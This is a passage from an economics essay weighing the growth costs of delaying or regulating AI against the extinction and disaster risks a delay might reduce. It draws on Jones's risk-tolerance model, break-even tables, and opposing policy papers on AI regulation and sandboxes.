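The guarantee covers companies that are at least as willing to take risks as society. If fear of lawsuits made a company too cautious, a cap would not speed it up. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out foreign rivals and users who evade the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't work out how high the caps should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training large models looks premature in hindsight, and their argument supports gradual release with regular reviews more than a ban or a fixed wait.

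### How much risk is growth worth?

No one could learn from experiencing the worst outcome, human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

Whether slowing AI deployment is worthwhile depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones estimated from American data that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. With a γ of 2, that puts an average American's wellbeing at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and unlimited consumption is 7. A large risk of death is therefore not worth taking to gain at most one more point.

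The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in Jones's model if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The third column assumes that AI also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The last column assumes that AI makes consumption unlimited immediately but doesn't lengthen lives.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption |
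|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the benefit and the danger are both measured in years of life. Better medicine is therefore a stronger reason than higher income to deploy AI quickly.

Rich and poor people would choose differently about using a risky AI. Suppose AI raised growth to 10% but carried a 2% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones's rule is to use it only if a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, the average American should refuse, because a year of life is worth six years' consumption to them. A person who consumes half as much should accept, because a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to them. A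 slowdown designed for rich countries could therefore deny poorer people a gamble they would have reason to take.

Jones called his yearly risk figures "completely made up" and offered them only as illustrations. His model compares using AI with not using it and does not include a delay that makes AI safer. He notes that waiting could be best until the risk can't be reduced any further.

### What a delay would have to prevent

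A delay pays for itself when

fall in the chance of a disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the delay

In the slow case, where AI adds one percentage point to yearly growth, a one-year delay lowers output in the tenth year by 1%. In the fast case, where AI adds ten points, the same delay lowers it by 8.9%. The table shows how many percentage points the delay would have to cut from the chance of a disaster to be worthwhile, if that loss occurred only once.

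| Loss from the disaster | Slow case, delay costs 1% | Fast case, delay costs 8.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a year's output | 10 | 89 |
| Half a year's output | 2 | 17.8 |
| A full year's output | 1 | 8.9 |
| Ten years' output | 0.1 | 0.89 |

The table also applies if both losses are permanent. A delay that permanently lowers output by 1% breaks even if it takes 10 percentage points off the chance of a disaster that would permanently lower output by 10%.

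A delay has to reduce the risk of disaster by much more if it lowers output permanently and the disaster would lower it only temporarily. With a discount rate of 4% and normal growth of 2%, losing 1% of output forever is as bad as losing half of one year's output now. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the chance of losing a full year's output by 50 percentage points. In the fast case, the permanent loss is worth about four and a half years' output, so no delay could be worthwhile just to avoid losing one year's output. Whether users catch up after a delay therefore matters as much as how long the delay lasts.

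Extinction changes the result again, because people lose their lives as well as their income. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a permanent 1% loss is worth accepting to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.17 percentage points, and an 8.9% loss by about 1.5 points. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. If the risk is that high, the delay would have to remove about a sixtieth of it to justify the 1% loss in the slow case, and about a seventh to justify the 8.9% loss in the fast case. The fast case is probably the better guide because, as Jones points out, AI powerful enough to transform growth is also the most likely to threaten humanity.

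A delay produces this benefit only if safety researchers, regulators or companies use the time to reduce the risk. If the chance of disaster would be 10% whenever the technology arrives, waiting a year does little more than postpone the danger by a year. If half of the dangerous use escapes the control, these groups also have to reduce the risk from the other half by twice as much for the same benefit.

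### The case against controls and the case for them

Critics of AI regulation focus on what it prevents people from making. In a Cato Institute paper, *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, Levine (2025) defines the short-run cost of a rule as the expense of running it plus the output it prevents, and the long-run cost as "the projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". He reports that US state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, of which fewer than 100 became law, and argues that many states lack the technical staff to enforce such laws well.

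Levine's main example is a Colorado law that makes developers and users of AI identify and reduce potential harms in advance. Dozens of small businesses objected, and the governor worried that it would deter the industry. These reactions are evidence of what people expected, not of lost output. The best support for Levine's concern comes from other cases, such as the fall in app launches around the time the EU's data-protection law took effect and Chari's finding that easier entry accounted for most of the productivity gain from delicensing.

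*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues, by contrast, that safety rules need not reduce growth. It cites a review of 58 studies in which environmental rules encouraged innovation, and credits California's rules on zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. It also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to thin capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, and restrictive immigration and labour rules.

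This evidence shows that regulation and innovation can go together, but it doesn't show that regulation has no economic cost. New inventions in clean technology can come at the expense of other research, and one carmaker's success is weak evidence about the average firm. Bradford's explanation is consistent with regulation being a smaller cause of Europe's lag. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* itself accepts that compliance costs can be real, especially for smaller firms.

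Its argument about international competition is harder to answer. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules to stay ahead may gain only a few months' lead. But that speed also weakens the case for one country acting alone, because its controls could delay a dangerous capability worldwide by only a few months.

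The two sides agree on one policy, the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under supervision with some relief from the usual rules. Levine praises Utah's sandboxes for AI and legal services. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened, where approval took 40% less time than usual and firms raised 15% more money. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so part of the gain may be due to the quality of those firms. Since the comparison is with ordinary approval, the result is better evidence for faster regulation than for the claim that regulation costs nothing.

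Studies of economic growth cannot settle this dispute, because they can measure a rule's costs but seldom the harm it prevents. Suppose a rule eliminates a 1% annual chance of a disaster that destroys a full year's output. The rule is worth 1% of output a year on average, a large benefit for a single rule. Even without the rule, though, there would be a 74% chance of no such disaster in a given 30-year period. A study of that period would then find the rule's cost but no benefit. Longer records would not help much with AI, because the models that worry regulators most did not exist until this year.
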